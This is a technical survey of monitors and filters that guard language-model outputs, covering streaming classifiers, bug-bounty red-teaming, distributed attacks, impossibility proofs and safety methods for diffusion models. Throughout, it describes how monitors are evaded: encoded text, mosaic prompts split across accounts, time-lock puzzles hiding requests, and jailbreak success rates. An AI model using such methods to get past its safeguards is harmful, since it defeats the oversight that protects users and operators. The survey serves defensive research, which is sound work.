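| ordinary test question | the original response | general accuracy |
| harmful | a refusal | whether the monitor judges only the request |
| ordinary test question | harmless opening, harmless continuation | false alarms on openings |
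| ordinary test question | background or a disclaimer, then harmful text | late halts |
| background text, then the question | harmful | confusion caused by a long request |
| several questions, one of them harmful | harmless answers, then a harmful one | a long request and a late start together |

To find where the harm starts, a language model judged the first sentence, then the first two, and so on until the text became unsafe. People then checked 210 samples by hand, and a larger version has 2,428. The 210 samples average 35 per row of the table. If a monitor gets 32 of 35 right, its true accuracy could be from about 78% to 97%, so an operator should collect several hundred samples of each kind that matters.

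The Ant Group researchers also kept only the original examples whose labels three language models agreed on. This removes mislabelled examples, but also many borderline ones, where monitors make most of their mistakes. An operator has to add borderline examples separately.

### Why F1 on full responses can hide a late halt

F1 does not measure how early a monitor stops a harmful response. If one monitor stops every harmful response at its first harmful sentence and another stops the same responses at their last word, both have the same F1, although the second lets users read nearly everything. Even an F1 computed during streaming has this problem, as *ADTGuard* acknowledges, because it counts an alarm at any point as a success.

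The results in *SentGuard* show how much F1 can conceal. The last two columns come from checking each response sentence by sentence.

| Test set | Monitor | F1, full responses | Harmful responses flagged within two sentences | Harmless responses stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | GPT-5.5 | 74.4 | 39.4% | 16.3% |
| WildGuardTest | WildGuard | 75.3 | 71.5% | 11.0% |
| StreamSafe | GPT-5.5 | 95.8 | 31.1% | 7.4% |
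| StreamSafe | WildGuard | 95.4 | 61.5% | 45.2% |
| StreamSafe | Llama Guard 3 | 91.8 | 74.8% | 59.4% |

On WildGuardTest, GPT-5.5 and WildGuard had nearly the same F1, but GPT-5.5 flagged far fewer harmful responses early and stopped more harmless ones. On StreamSafe, WildGuard again flagged harmful responses earlier, but it stopped almost half of the harmless responses, so many of its early alarms were probably right by chance. Llama Guard 3 seems to do reasonably well on full responses but would be unusable as a streaming monitor on this data.

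Choosing a probe by its score on whole responses can also mean picking one that is worse at locating the harm. The *SingProbe Technical Report* compares probes trained on the same data and the same model, using the AUC, the chance that a random harmful example scores higher than a random harmless one. On SingStreamBench, the training method from *Kelp* had the highest AUC for whole responses, 0.994 against 0.992 for SingProbe, but its AUC for individual tokens was only 0.909, against 0.960 for SingProbe.

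Kavumba and colleagues classify each monitor's first alarm as on time, late or missed. This is more informative than F1, but it counts an alarm raised before the harm starts as on time. A test that marks where the harm starts should count these early alarms separately. It should also include matched pairs like those that showed that HaloGuard judges only the request.

The choice of harmless responses matters just as much. In the *SingProbe Technical Report*, Llama Guard 3 flagged 0.07% of responses to questions about mathematics, programming and general knowledge. In *SentGuard*, Llama Guard 3 stopped 15.2% of the harmless responses in XSTest, where the requests sound dangerous. Part of the gap arises because *SentGuard* checked every sentence, while the *SingProbe Technical Report* checked each response once at the end. But the first set of responses is also easier, since almost any monitor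 will let through harmless answers about subjects like mathematics.

### Letting people attack it

Cunningham and colleagues gave outside testers eight forbidden questions and paid up to $35,000 for a method that got detailed answers. A language model graded each answer against a list of points taken from an unguarded model's answer. Showing testers sample questions and grading lists helped them spend less time on attacks that would not have counted. To keep casual use from inflating the number of attempts, the researchers counted only queries from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused.

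Lenin and colleagues run a weekly cycle of four days of attacks and three days of retraining. They attribute each successful attack to the guard that should have stopped it, either the request guard or the response guard. They then train on the attack, together with a harmless answer to the same request. An operator who copies this should hold some attacks back from training, because otherwise the next test will mainly measure whether the monitor has memorized the earlier attacks.

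Tests should also include long responses. HaloGuard 2.0 was trained on texts of up to 2,048 tokens, so it could miss harmful content that follows a long harmless passage. Lenin and colleagues now run it on both the start and end of a long response, which roughly doubles the length it covers but leaves the middle of a much longer response unchecked. An operator can either limit response length or run HaloGuard on a moving window of text as the model writes.

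### When the meaning depends on the prompt

An output-only classifier processes the response without the prompt, so it cannot detect harm that depends on what the user asked. For example, the answer "Yes, that is perfectly safe" is dangerous only if the user asked about something dangerous. Attackers can exploit this by writing a prompt that gives innocent words in the answer another meaning.

The natural remedy is an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and the growing response together. Cunningham and colleagues compared one with Anthropic's earlier design, which used one classifier for prompts and another for outputs alone. A high-risk vulnerability is again an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of the eight questions.

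| | Prompt classifier and output-only classifier | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Attackers' queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Attacks that answered all eight questions | 4, after 27 hours on average | 1, after 100 hours |
| Ordinary traffic refused | 0.073% | 0.038% |
| Relative computing cost | 100% | 150% |
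| Model guarded | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 |

The exchange classifier had less than half the older system's rate of vulnerabilities, but the counts are small. At the older system's rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four vulnerabilities instead of two. If the two systems were equally strong, the exchange classifier would still do at least this well about a quarter of the time.

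The systems also guarded different models, though Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this matters much, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier. A more serious problem is that the exchange classifier was larger than the output-only classifier it replaced, so some of the improvement may come from its size instead of from reading the prompt. The number of queries is also a poor measure of effort, since one skilled attacker can achieve more with a hundred than a beginner can with ten thousand.

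Adding the two later systems, which also read prompt and response together, brings the total to 8 vulnerabilities in about 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000. Chance alone would produce a gap this large in the same direction about 4% of the time. But Anthropic changed the classifiers, some of the questions and the rewards between tests, so this comparison, like the earlier one, can't isolate the effect of reading prompt and response together. The main argument for exchange classifiers is that some answers can't be judged without the question. They also refuse a smaller share of ordinary traffic.

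An exchange classifier can also learn HaloGuard's shortcut, so it needs matched pairs in both training and testing.

### Harm spread over several answers

A user can also split a harmful task into parts and ask for each in a separate conversation. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, call this a mosaic prompt. Their example is ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Many of its individual functions also appear in ordinary programs, so a monitor that checks each conversation separately would be right to allow them.

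*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes people who used a model to get remote jobs under false identities. They asked for cover letters and answers to interview questions, which millions of honest applicants also want. Only someone comparing many users' requests could see the pattern.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) measured how much detection depends on where the parts of an attack appear. At modest false alarm rates, a standard monitor caught essentially all cyberattacks split into successive steps. When the steps ran in separate contexts under different accounts, it caught only 20%. A stateful monitor, which remembers activity across accounts, caught distributed attacks 30% earlier than standard monitors and added negligible delay for about 99% of traffic. It also helped against ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers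 reuse variants of the same prompt on several accounts.

Monitoring for patterns across requests has limits. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), the harder attacks hide the pattern by inserting an unrelated harmless request after every real one. An agent may also do damage, such as stealing a password, several steps before the request that completes the plan, so a monitor that flags only complete plans can be too late. An operator who compares conversations across accounts also has to store and link them, which reduces users' privacy somewhat.

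*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) argues that tests should measure how much a set of answers helps somebody infer dangerous information, not just whether each answer is dangerous. It concedes that defences against such inference inevitably make a model less useful to honest users. For most services, the sensible compromise is to keep answering harmless questions and watch accounts for suspicious combinations, because blocking the questions would be worse.

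### Disguised text and weaker languages

Attackers can also ask for harmful content in disguised form. The best defense is to include disguised text in both training and testing and to give the monitor the prompt.

Users of some languages get weaker protection even without an attack. Lenin and colleagues tested their multilingual monitor on 1,709 conversations, each in 17 languages. F1 was 88.4 in Spanish, 87.1 in English, 73.9 in Thai and 64.2 in Hindi. Harder topics cannot explain the gap because the conversations were the same in every language, but poor translations might explain some of it.

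Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers but often makes up a small share of the training data. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*'s breakdown of the data for Generative Qwen3Guard, Chinese makes up 27% and English 22%, while Hindi is grouped under "others", which total about 5%. The Qwen team used machine translation to fill gaps. Translated data can teach a monitor the words for a bomb, but it will miss slang and insults that have no English original.

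HaloGuard's multilingual training data also doesn't mark where harm begins in non-English responses, so every harmful response in another language counts as harmful from its first token. Training data of this kind led the first English version to classify requests instead of answers. The multilingual data has no conversations that mix languages either, as many bilingual people do.

Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages, but that does not mean it protects speakers of all of them equally well. The best way to address this is to collect original examples from native speakers and report results for each language. Until a monitor is good enough in a given language, an operator can hold back more text before showing it or send doubtful cases to a larger model.

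### Blocking legitimate text

Nurses, lawyers, historians and security engineers all need answers that share vocabulary with harmful ones. Lenin and colleagues distinguish three kinds of false alarm, each with its own remedy:

| Cause of the false alarm | Example | Remedy in training |
|---|---|---|
| the topic | an explanation of a software flaw for people who have to repair it | legitimate text on the same topic, at several levels of detail |
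| a word with two meanings | "shoot" in advice on photography | harmless uses of the word |
| the request | a refusal to answer a harmful question | harmless and harmful answers to the same request |

The position of a false alarm in the answer helps identify its cause. In an intermediate version of HaloGuard 2.0, 37% of false alarms came within the first three tokens, before the answer contained anything of substance, so the request almost certainly triggered them. If most false alarms come in the middle of long technical answers, the topic is a more likely cause.

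The remedies do not always work. Corrective training sharply reduced the false alarm rate on XSTest, but only lowered it from 27.7% to 27.0% on Aegis 2.0, one of the public test sets. Raising the threshold for everybody is a poor remedy because the problem is concentrated in a few professions.

An operator can instead give trusted users more freedom than unknown ones. Glukhov and colleagues recommend such access controls, which are standard in computer security. A hospital could have a looser threshold for its own staff, for example. The operator then has to verify who those people are and protect their accounts, because anyone who stole one would get the weaker filter.

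### Labels that carry their makers' views

The labels used to train a monitor come from people or, increasingly, from other language models. For Generative Qwen3Guard, several Qwen models voted on whether each example was safe. Their votes matched a small set of human labels with an F1 above 0.9. But if the models all make the same mistake, voting will not correct it, and people who follow the same written policy may make it too.

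Even the balance of safe and unsafe examples in the data changes the verdicts. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* states that when the researchers doubled the share of safe examples without changing the policy, the model became more permissive and reclassified some borderline cases from unsafe to safe.

The researchers used this effect to create their "controversial" label. They trained a stricter and a more lenient version of Qwen's model by changing the balance, and marked an example as controversial when the two classified it differently. These examples may differ from the ones the public disagrees about. This matters most for politics, where the monitor's strict and lenient modes gave very different results.

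Word-level labels also contain errors. Ant Group's researchers inspected FineHarm's part-of-speech labels by hand and found substantial noise. They also doubt that a single word can have a stable safety label.

To find such biases, an operator can have people outside the company label a sample without seeing the monitor's verdicts. The labelers should include people from the groups most affected. Where the labelers disagree with each other, the question is one of policy, and more training data will not settle it.

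### What the impossibility results prove

Several researchers have proved that perfect filtering is impossible. The proofs are valid, but each depends on assumptions that matter in practice.

Glukhov and colleagues begin with an operator who may want to block harmful code written by a model. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. Whether an arbitrary program is harmful is therefore undecidable.

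The theorem assumes computers with unlimited memory. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it does not strictly apply to real computers, whose programs and memory are finite. The theorem also rules out only a filter that is right about every program, a limit antivirus software has worked under for decades. A filter may still recognise many harmful programs, approve many simple ones, and block whatever it cannot analyse.

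Their next result covers finite texts. It makes three assumptions:

- The model can apply any reversible transformation that the user requests, such as a code in which "water" stands for "vinegar".
- The user may know how to reverse a transformation that the filter does not know.
- A disguised version of a forbidden text is also forbidden.

Suppose the filter permits "water" and forbids "vinegar". The user and the model might be using the code above, in which "water" stands for "vinegar", so the filter must forbid "water" too. The same argument applies to any permitted text, so the filter must permit everything or nothing.

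The weak point of this result is that text counts as a violation if it could possibly have a forbidden coded meaning. A practical filter can estimate how likely it is that a recipe with water in it is really about vinegar. The user also has to tell the model about the code, usually in the prompt, where an exchange classifier can read it. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the result does not cover filters that read both inputs and outputs, although they expect undecidability and mosaic prompts to remain problems.

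In the extreme form of the mosaic argument, a user could in principle request a forbidden text one bit at a time from a service that permits only two answers, with one answer meaning 0 and the other meaning 1. No filter on single outputs could prevent this, but a text of 1,000 characters, at eight bits each, would take 8,000 requests, which an operator could notice or limit. A more realistic mosaic requires the user to know which parts to request and how to assemble them, and someone who knows that needs the model less.

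Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, ask instead how much computation a filter needs. They rely on time-lock puzzles, which somebody can create quickly but which take a long time to solve. A well-known puzzle asks for

r^(2^t) mod n, where n is the product of two secret prime numbers.

The puzzle's creator knows the primes and can take a shortcut of a few thousand multiplications. Everybody else has to square the number t times in sequence, perhaps a billion times, and using more computers does not speed this up. In the proof, a harmful request is locked inside such a puzzle and hidden in the random choices that produce an ordinary-looking prompt. A model with enough time can recover the request, but a filter that runs much faster cannot distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

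This result rests on four assumptions: that such puzzles exist, as most cryptographers believe; that the filter has much less computing time than the model; that harmless prompts vary enough to hide the puzzle; and that the model is built to look for the puzzle and solve it. Ball and colleagues call this model's behaviour contrived. The result implies that no fast prompt filter can work for every possible model, but a filter may still work well for a particular model that doesn't look for and solve such puzzles. If a harmful prompt gets past the filter and the model writes a readable harmful answer, an output monitor can still catch it.

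Ball and colleagues also prove a result about output filters that holds even if the filter runs longer than the model. It applies when the harm is so hard to recognise that only the outside world, with more computing time, can reveal it. Their example is a complex business plan that quietly leads a company to exclude certain customers. The theorem does not apply to harm that is easy to recognise in the text, such as plain instructions for mixing bleach and vinegar.

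The later version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), adds experiments in which 34% of 1,097 jailbreak prompts passed Llama Guard 2 and 79% passed ShieldGemma. Simple encodings raised the figure for Llama Guard 2 to between 66% and 88%. These are small, older filters, and better training can reduce failures to read encoded text. The experiments therefore show that weak filters are easy to fool, which is separate from what the theorem proves.

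Ball and colleagues conclude from their proofs that safety needs as many resources as capability does, along with access to the model's internals. That goes further than the theorems, which concern the worst case. But the results give operators a reason to look inside the model. The proofs are about filters that see only text, so they don't apply to a probe, though a probe could still fail.

In June 2026, the US standards institute NIST announced a related proof by Apostol Vassilev, one of its scientists, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof builds on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems. It shows that a successful prompt exists but doesn't show attackers how to find one.

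Practical filters can make a successful attack harder to find. The attacks on Anthropic's systems took tens of hours of work, and some of them damaged the answers that attackers wanted. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two of them to Claude Opus 4, its score on a test of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. Skilled testers outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, but they needed automated tools and a great deal of effort. Vassilev advises continuing to search for new attacks, updating the guardrails when one succeeds, and limiting the damage in the meantime, until an attack takes more resources than most attackers have.

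## Stopping a diffusion model that does not write left to right

A streaming monitor works on a prefix, which is text that has no gaps, grows only at its right end and is never revised. A diffusion model's draft may meet none of these conditions until it is finished, so an operator has to either wait until the draft has become an ordinary prefix or use a control designed for unfinished drafts.

### Why prefix monitoring fails on a draft

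Ordinary classifiers do much worse on text that breaks off early, and a draft with gaps throughout is even less like normal writing. The missing words may also determine the meaning, like the "Never" that the model filled in last in the bleach example.

Halting rules are also difficult to use with diffusion models. Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma produces about 20 tokens per pass on average, so a monitor that runs after every pass receives many new tokens at once and cannot react to the first harmful word in time to prevent the second. A rule that waits for two unsafe tokens in a row is hard to apply because the model may fill neighbouring positions many steps apart.

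An alarm can even be about a word that the model is about to remove. *Blurring the Block Boundaries* (2026) explains that DiffusionGemma can revoke a token it has already accepted. The paper tests a decoder that starts on the next block before finishing the current one. On a set of programming tasks, 2.0% of the tokens that this decoder accepted early changed later in one test, and 4.3% in another. The rate could be higher for prose, which may be less predictable than code.

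### What gets easier

An autoregressive model has to generate extra text to show where an answer is heading, but a diffusion model shows a rough draft of the whole block, or even the whole answer, before it finishes. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) examined these drafts for 800 real user prompts. At every step, they looked at the tokens the model gave more than 3% probability. Most of these tokens were the same as the final token at that position, similar to it, or the same as a final token up to ten positions away.

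This result probably overstates how readable early drafts are. Engels and colleagues let the model run for all 48 steps, although it normally stops after 12 to 16, so many of the drafts they counted came after the text had settled.

DiffusionGemma also passes a list of numbers for each position from one step to the next, and nobody can read these lists directly. When Engels and colleagues restricted each list to the eight most probable tokens, the model did as well as before on reasoning and programming tests. The model therefore doesn't seem to depend on information that a monitor couldn't read.

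Correction is easier as well. Unlike rollback, remasking can blank a harmful phrase and keep the words on both sides.

Diffusion models are so fast that a service may not need to stream their answers. At the speed that Inception reports for Mercury 3, a 1,000-token answer takes about one second. A service can wait for the complete answer and run a full-text classifier on it before showing it to the user, which avoids having to judge drafts. Users would still have to wait for long reasoning and very long answers.

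### Checking at block boundaries

When a model writes block by block, each finished block extends an ordinary prefix. In DiffusionGemma, the procedure is as follows:

1. The model reads the prompt and stores its internal representation of it.
2. It fills a block of 256 positions with random tokens and revises them until they settle.
3. It reads the finished block from left to right and adds it to the stored text.
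4. It starts the next block.

An operator can run a monitor between the second and third steps. It reads the request, the earlier blocks and the new block, which together form a text with no gaps, so a monitor trained on prefixes works without retraining. It can also score the new block token by token and apply its usual halting rule. If it raises an alarm, the service discards the block before the user sees any of it.

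The block then serves as a buffer that adds little delay. DiffusionGemma writes about 1,500 tokens a second on one high-end chip, so a block takes 0.17 seconds. An autoregressive model at 50 tokens a second would need about five seconds to fill a buffer of that size. The monitor's running time matters more at DiffusionGemma's speed. A check of 36 milliseconds, the average for SentGuard, would make each block take about a fifth longer if the model waited for the result. The model can instead start the next block during the check, and the service can discard that block if the monitor flags the previous one.

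Smaller blocks allow more checks, since each check happens at a block boundary. A 1,000-token answer has four boundaries with 256-token blocks and 32 boundaries with 32-token blocks. A model that fills positions anywhere in the answer has only one boundary, at the end.

When a decoder overlaps blocks, as in *Blurring the Block Boundaries*, the model has already drafted part of the next block by the time it finalises the current one. The service can still safely check the finalised block, but after an alarm it must also discard the draft, because the model generated it with the harmful text in its context.

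Many current diffusion models write block by block. *How to Build a Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, 2026) lists this method among the components of real-world systems because it allows answers of any length. DiffusionGemma (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, *DiffusionGemma*, 10 June 2026), LLaDA 2.1 mini and NVIDIA's Nemotron Diffusion all work this way. Mardani (2026), in *Large Language Continuous Diffusion Models*, also trained the model Sigma block by block. Sigma removes noise from embeddings instead of filling in blanks, so its unfinished blocks contain no words, and the natural place for a text monitor is the block boundary. Inception does not state in its announcement whether Mercury 3 writes in blocks, so a customer who wants to rely on block boundaries would have to ask.

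Most language models are still autoregressive, as Dieleman (2026) notes in *Continuous diffusion language models*, but some businesses depend on diffusion. According to Inception's *Introducing Mercury 2.5*, thousands of developers have built with Mercury 2, dozens of enterprises run it in production, and usage has grown more than tenfold since its launch. Early customers of Mercury 3 use it for web-browsing agents, tutoring, search and customer support. These are the company's own figures, and they don't include total traffic.

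### A2D: an end marker in place of harmful text

A2D, the method of Jeung and colleagues, trains the model to stop itself. Wherever harmful text would go, the model learns to predict its end marker, the token that normally closes a response. Each training step works like this:

1. Draw an example from a mixed set of harmful and safe responses, and draw a random number t between 0 and 1.
2. Turn each token of the response into a blank with probability λ = (1 − ε)t + ε, where ε is a small minimum.
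3. If the response is harmful, set the target for every blank to the end marker. If it is safe, set the target to the original token.
4. Adjust the model to make the targets more probable at the blanks.

For example, if the harmful response "Mix the bleach with vinegar" is masked to "Mix the □ with □", the model learns to put an end marker in both gaps. Because t varies, training covers drafts from nearly empty to nearly complete, with gaps in random places. The model should therefore react to harm at any step and in any order of writing.

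The safe examples include harmless answers to harmful requests. Without them, the model could learn only to recognise dangerous requests, as the first version of HaloGuard did. The appendix lists 1,733 harmful and 1,288 safe examples, but the main text gives a total of 30,000.

Jeung and colleagues chose the end marker because models already write it often, both to close answers and to fill unused space. Three other tokens, including "the", gave similar protection but lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 63 to between 55 and 61.

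They interpret the trained model as a writer with a built-in classifier. With h for the chance that the current draft is harmful and G for the model's ordinary probabilities,

P(end marker | draft) ≈ h

P(v | draft) ≈ (1 − h) · G(v | draft), for every other token v

If h is 0.9 and the model would normally give "vinegar" a probability of 60%, A2D lowers that to 6% and gives the end marker 90%. The factor 1 − h is the same for every word, so A2D makes stopping more likely but does not steer the model from "vinegar" to "water" as value-based steering would.

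The table gives attack success rates for LLaDA on 160 harmful requests. The middle four rows are attacks.

| Test condition | LLaDA | LLaDA with A2D |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 14.6% | 2.1% |
| PAIR | 77.5% | 12.3% |
| ReNeLLM | 56.5% | 16.7% |
| Prefilling | 69.6% | 1.9% |
| DIJA | 82.9% | 1.3% |
| Average | 60.2% | 6.8% |

Ordinary refusal training on data from the same source reduced the average only to 51.5%. A2D also reduced the average on Dream, another open diffusion model, from 40.2% to 2.8%. LLaDA's scores in mathematics and general knowledge dropped by less than one point, and its programming score rose.

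The order of writing still made some difference. PAIR attacks on LLaDA with A2D succeeded 8.8% of the time when the model wrote right to left and 22.5% of the time when it wrote left to right. Without A2D, they succeeded more than 70% of the time in every order tested.

A2D caused no false refusals on XSTest. Results were mixed on 70 longer requests that also sound dangerous but are harmless. With A2D, LLaDA answered fewer of them (47.1%, down from 55.7%), while the newer LLaDA-1.5 answered more (54.3%, up from 45.7%). Each change is a difference of only six answers.

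### The end marker as an alarm

A service can use the end marker's probability at each step as a risk score, with no extra computation. According to Jeung and colleagues, this probability is high from the start when a request is openly harmful, and rises as the text turns harmful when the request is disguised.

They use the first pattern for early rejection. After the first step, the service checks the leftmost blank and stops if the end marker's probability there exceeds a threshold. Checking later positions would be misleading, because a short harmless answer such as "okay" also has end markers after its first word.

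Without early rejection, LLaDA-1.5 wrongly refused none of the XSTest requests. With early rejection at a threshold of 0.9, it refused harmful requests six times as fast but wrongly refused 1.6% of the XSTest requests. At 0.8, it refused harmful requests 19.3 times as fast as without early rejection, but false refusals rose further.

Early rejection effectively checks the request, because every position is still blank when the model makes its first prediction. The second pattern is closer to a streaming monitor, but Jeung and colleagues illustrate it with examples and report neither its recall nor its false alarm rate. An operator would have to measure both before relying on it.

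A2D also requires fine-tuning, so a customer of a closed model cannot add it. Its alarm comes from the same model that an attack is trying to mislead, which may be why PAIR and ReNeLLM still succeed in 12% to 17% of cases. Prompts that told the model to write at length or to avoid the end marker did not make the attacks more successful. However, as with backtracking tokens, a service should not let customers lower the end marker's probability.

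In one published example, the model wrote an agreeable first sentence and then only end markers. The service should replace such an answer with a refusal.

### Fixing refusal words before they fade

*Refusal-aware early commitment* (RAEC) requires no training. It is based on measurements in *Beyond Token Positions* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which examines whether a refusal matters because it comes first in the text or because the model commits to it early. The two can't be separated in an autoregressive model, which commits to tokens in the order they appear.

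To separate the effects of timing and position, one experiment placed "I'm sorry, I can't help you." at different points in a blank 128-token response before the first step. It used a version of LLaDA without safety training, which gave unsafe answers to 86.3% of harmful requests. With the refusal at the beginning, the rate fell to 7.7%. With the refusal three quarters of the way through, it still fell to 41.9%, because a diffusion model uses the words on both sides of each position. Timing and position therefore both matter. In a second test, locking a refusal word in place helped most in the first few steps and hardly at all once 16 to 32 steps had passed.

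Wang and colleagues then looked for refusal words in the first 16 positions of safe and unsafe answers. The last column gives the longest run of steps in which the combined probability of these words stayed above a set minimum.

| Answers | A refusal word was the top prediction at some step | The model fixed a refusal word | Average longest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, unsafe | 98% | 4.1% | 7.4 steps |
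| LLaDA, safe | 100% | 98% | 21.3 steps |
| Dream, unsafe | 96% | 2.0% | 4.9 steps |
| Dream, safe | 100% | 100% | 18.8 steps |

They conclude that unsafe answers usually contain signs of a refusal that fade before the model makes them final. The first column is weaker evidence than it looks, because the list of refusal words for LLaDA includes "but", "information" and "provide", which appear in all kinds of answers. The difference in how long the signal lasts is more convincing.

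RAEC watches the first eight positions during the first eight steps. It fixes the most probable refusal word at a blank position if four conditions hold:

- The refusal words together have at least a minimum probability, 0.59% for LLaDA.
- They exceed the total for words such as "Sure" and "Step" by at least 0.1 percentage points.
- At least one refusal word is among the ten most probable tokens.
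- All of this has been true for three steps in a row.

RAEC does this at most twice per response. The minimum probability is so low that RAEC can write "sorry" when "sorry" has 0.8%, "Sure" has 0.1% and a neutral word has 60%. Wang and colleagues set the minimum so that harmless programming requests would rarely reach it, but such requests have little in common with a nurse's question about overdoses.

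The gains were moderate. On the HarmBench requests, attack success fell from 28.8% to 23.3% for LLaDA and from 10.0% to 5.3% for Dream. With DIJA added, it fell from 40.5% to 34.0% for LLaDA and from 26.5% to 12.8% for Dream. On one set of 313 plain requests, LLaDA gave five unsafe answers instead of four. Scores on school mathematics and news classification fell by half a point at most.

Wang and colleagues also had two people judge LLaDA's answers to 100 requests under DIJA. Both counted fewer unsafe answers with RAEC than without it (7 instead of 14 for one, 8 instead of 12 for the other), so the improvement does not depend on the automatic judge.

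These tests include no harmless requests that sound dangerous, so they miss the most likely side effect. DIJA was also far weaker here than in other studies. On the same 100 requests, the automatic judge found that it succeeded against unprotected LLaDA 8% of the time, while Jeung and colleagues measured 87.5%. RAEC may therefore do worse against the attack at full strength.

### Blanking risky text and writing it again

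In *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models*, Lee, Han and Kim (2026) start from the opposite problem, harmful words that stay in the draft. They scored each token by how closely its activations matched a pattern typical of harmful text. In successful attacks on LLaDA, 80% of the tokens that were risky when the model filled them in were still risky 32 steps later, and 72% were still risky after 96 steps, so further denoising evidently does little to make a harmful draft safer.

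Their method has two parts. The first steers the model at every step. It averages the activations of the filled positions and computes a risk score s, which sets the strength of the steering:

g = (s − τ) / δ, limited to the range from 0 to 1

When the score is above the threshold τ, which is 7 for LLaDA, the method shifts the activations at the blank positions towards those typical of a refusal. If δ were 2, a score of 8 would give a shift of half strength, and any score below 7 would give no shift.

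The second part is a single check after the first block of 32 tokens. A probe with about 4,000 weights takes the block's average activations as input. If it flags the block, the system blanks the block and 80% of the tokens in the user's prompt, and the model fills both in again under steering. Blanking the prompt removes most of an attacker's wording. But after a false alarm, the model may answer a question that the user didn't ask, and counting only refusals would not reveal this error.

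The table gives attack success rates averaged over three attacks and two automatic judges.

| Requests | LLaDA before | LLaDA after | Dream before | Dream after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 41.4% | 22.7% | 18.5% | 17.3% |
| HarmBench | 50.4% | 24.9% | 21.3% | 19.3% |
| StrongReject | 47.5% | 25.6% | 21.0% | 18.5% |

The method roughly halved the rate on LLaDA but hardly changed it on Dream, where adding a safety instruction to the prompt did better on all three sets. Much of the gain on LLaDA came from one attack, which adds a fixed text to the prompt. Its success rate on JailbreakBench fell from 32.7% to 0.7%. DIJA still succeeded in 63.4% of cases, down from 85.5%. It succeeded in 84.0% of cases without the check and 73.5% without the steering, so the check contributed more.

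False refusals on XSTest rose slightly for LLaDA and fell from 33% to 24% for Dream. LLaDA also lost some accuracy in school mathematics.

Lee and colleagues recommend checking only once. Checking after every block lowered DIJA's success rate on LLaDA from 59.3% to 52.6%, as scored by one judge, but raised the added computation from 19.5% to 39.4%. They consider the improvement too small to justify the extra computation. However, their responses were only four blocks (128 tokens) long. In a longer answer, a single check after 32 tokens would miss any harm that begins later, so an operator should check every block.

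### Autoregressive counterparts

| Control for a diffusion model | Closest autoregressive counterpart | What the operator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor at each block boundary | streaming monitor with a buffer | finished blocks before the user sees them |
| A2D training | model trained to write a reset token | weights and fine-tuning |
| End marker's probability as an alarm | probe on the model's activations | a model trained with A2D, and its probabilities |
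| RAEC | SafeDecoding | probabilities and control over which positions the decoder fixes |
| Adaptive steering | SafeInfer's change to the activations | activations at every step |
| Remasking after an alarm | rollback | a probe and control over the decoder |

For a model that writes in blocks, the boundary monitor is the best place to start. It requires no change to the model, and an operator can test it with the same responses and halting rules used for an autoregressive system. It also uses a separate network, so it can catch harmful text that A2D or RAEC fails to prevent.

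## Steering diffusion models and comparing them with the token-by-token baseline

A block monitor discards harmful text after it has formed. Steering is meant to prevent the text from forming, as value-weighted decoding does for an autoregressive model, but in a diffusion model it has to act on many positions at once.

### The Safety-Aware Denoiser

*The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (Yusuf, Jiang and Park, 2026) presents SAD, a method that steers a model using a stored set of unsafe texts, without retraining. At each denoising step, SAD uses those texts to estimate which words would fill each blank in an unsafe text, then pushes the model's prediction away from those words.

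SAD starts from an exact identity that earlier work derived for image models. Suppose that, given the current draft, the finished text has a chance u of being unsafe. The model's probabilities P at a blank are then a mixture of S, the probabilities if the text ends up safe, and U, the probabilities if it ends up unsafe:

P = (1 − u) · S + u · U

Solving for S gives

S = P + β · (P − U), with β = u / (1 − u)

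The safe prediction is the model's own prediction, moved away from the unsafe one. The distance depends on β, the odds that the text will turn out unsafe. The table applies this to the bleach example, using invented values of U and setting u to 20%, so β is 0.25.

| Word in the blank | Model's probability (P) | In unsafe texts (U) | Exact safe probability (S) | SAD's practical formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
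| water | 64% | 8% | 78% | 78% |
| vinegar | 24% | 80% | 10% | 13% |
| salt | 9% | 8% | 9% | 7% |
| sand | 3% | 4% | 3% | 2% |

For "vinegar", the calculation is 24 + 0.25 × (24 − 80) = 10. The ideal rule for steering an autoregressive model would give the same 10%, since both follow from Bayes' rule.

Unlike the autoregressive rule, the exact identity can still produce unsafe texts, because a diffusion model fills several positions independently in one step. Suppose that half of the safe texts say "mix oil with vinegar" and the other half say "mix bleach with water". Then "oil" and "bleach" each have an exact safe probability of 50% at the second position, as do "vinegar" and "water" at the fourth. A step that fills both positions writes the unsafe text "mix bleach with vinegar" a quarter of the time.

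The practical version also replaces most of the identity with estimates:

- To estimate U, SAD compares the draft with 500 to 1,000 stored texts and averages their words at each blank, giving more weight to texts that match the draft. Strictly, a text that disagrees with the draft at a single filled position should get no weight. But the model wrote the draft itself, so within a few steps no stored text would be left. SAD therefore gives mismatches a small weight instead.
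- To compute β exactly, SAD would also need to know how well the draft fits safe texts, which means nearly all of the training data. It uses only the match with the unsafe texts and multiplies it by a constant, η, that the operator sets by hand. It therefore can't distinguish a draft that resembles the unsafe texts from one that resembles everything.
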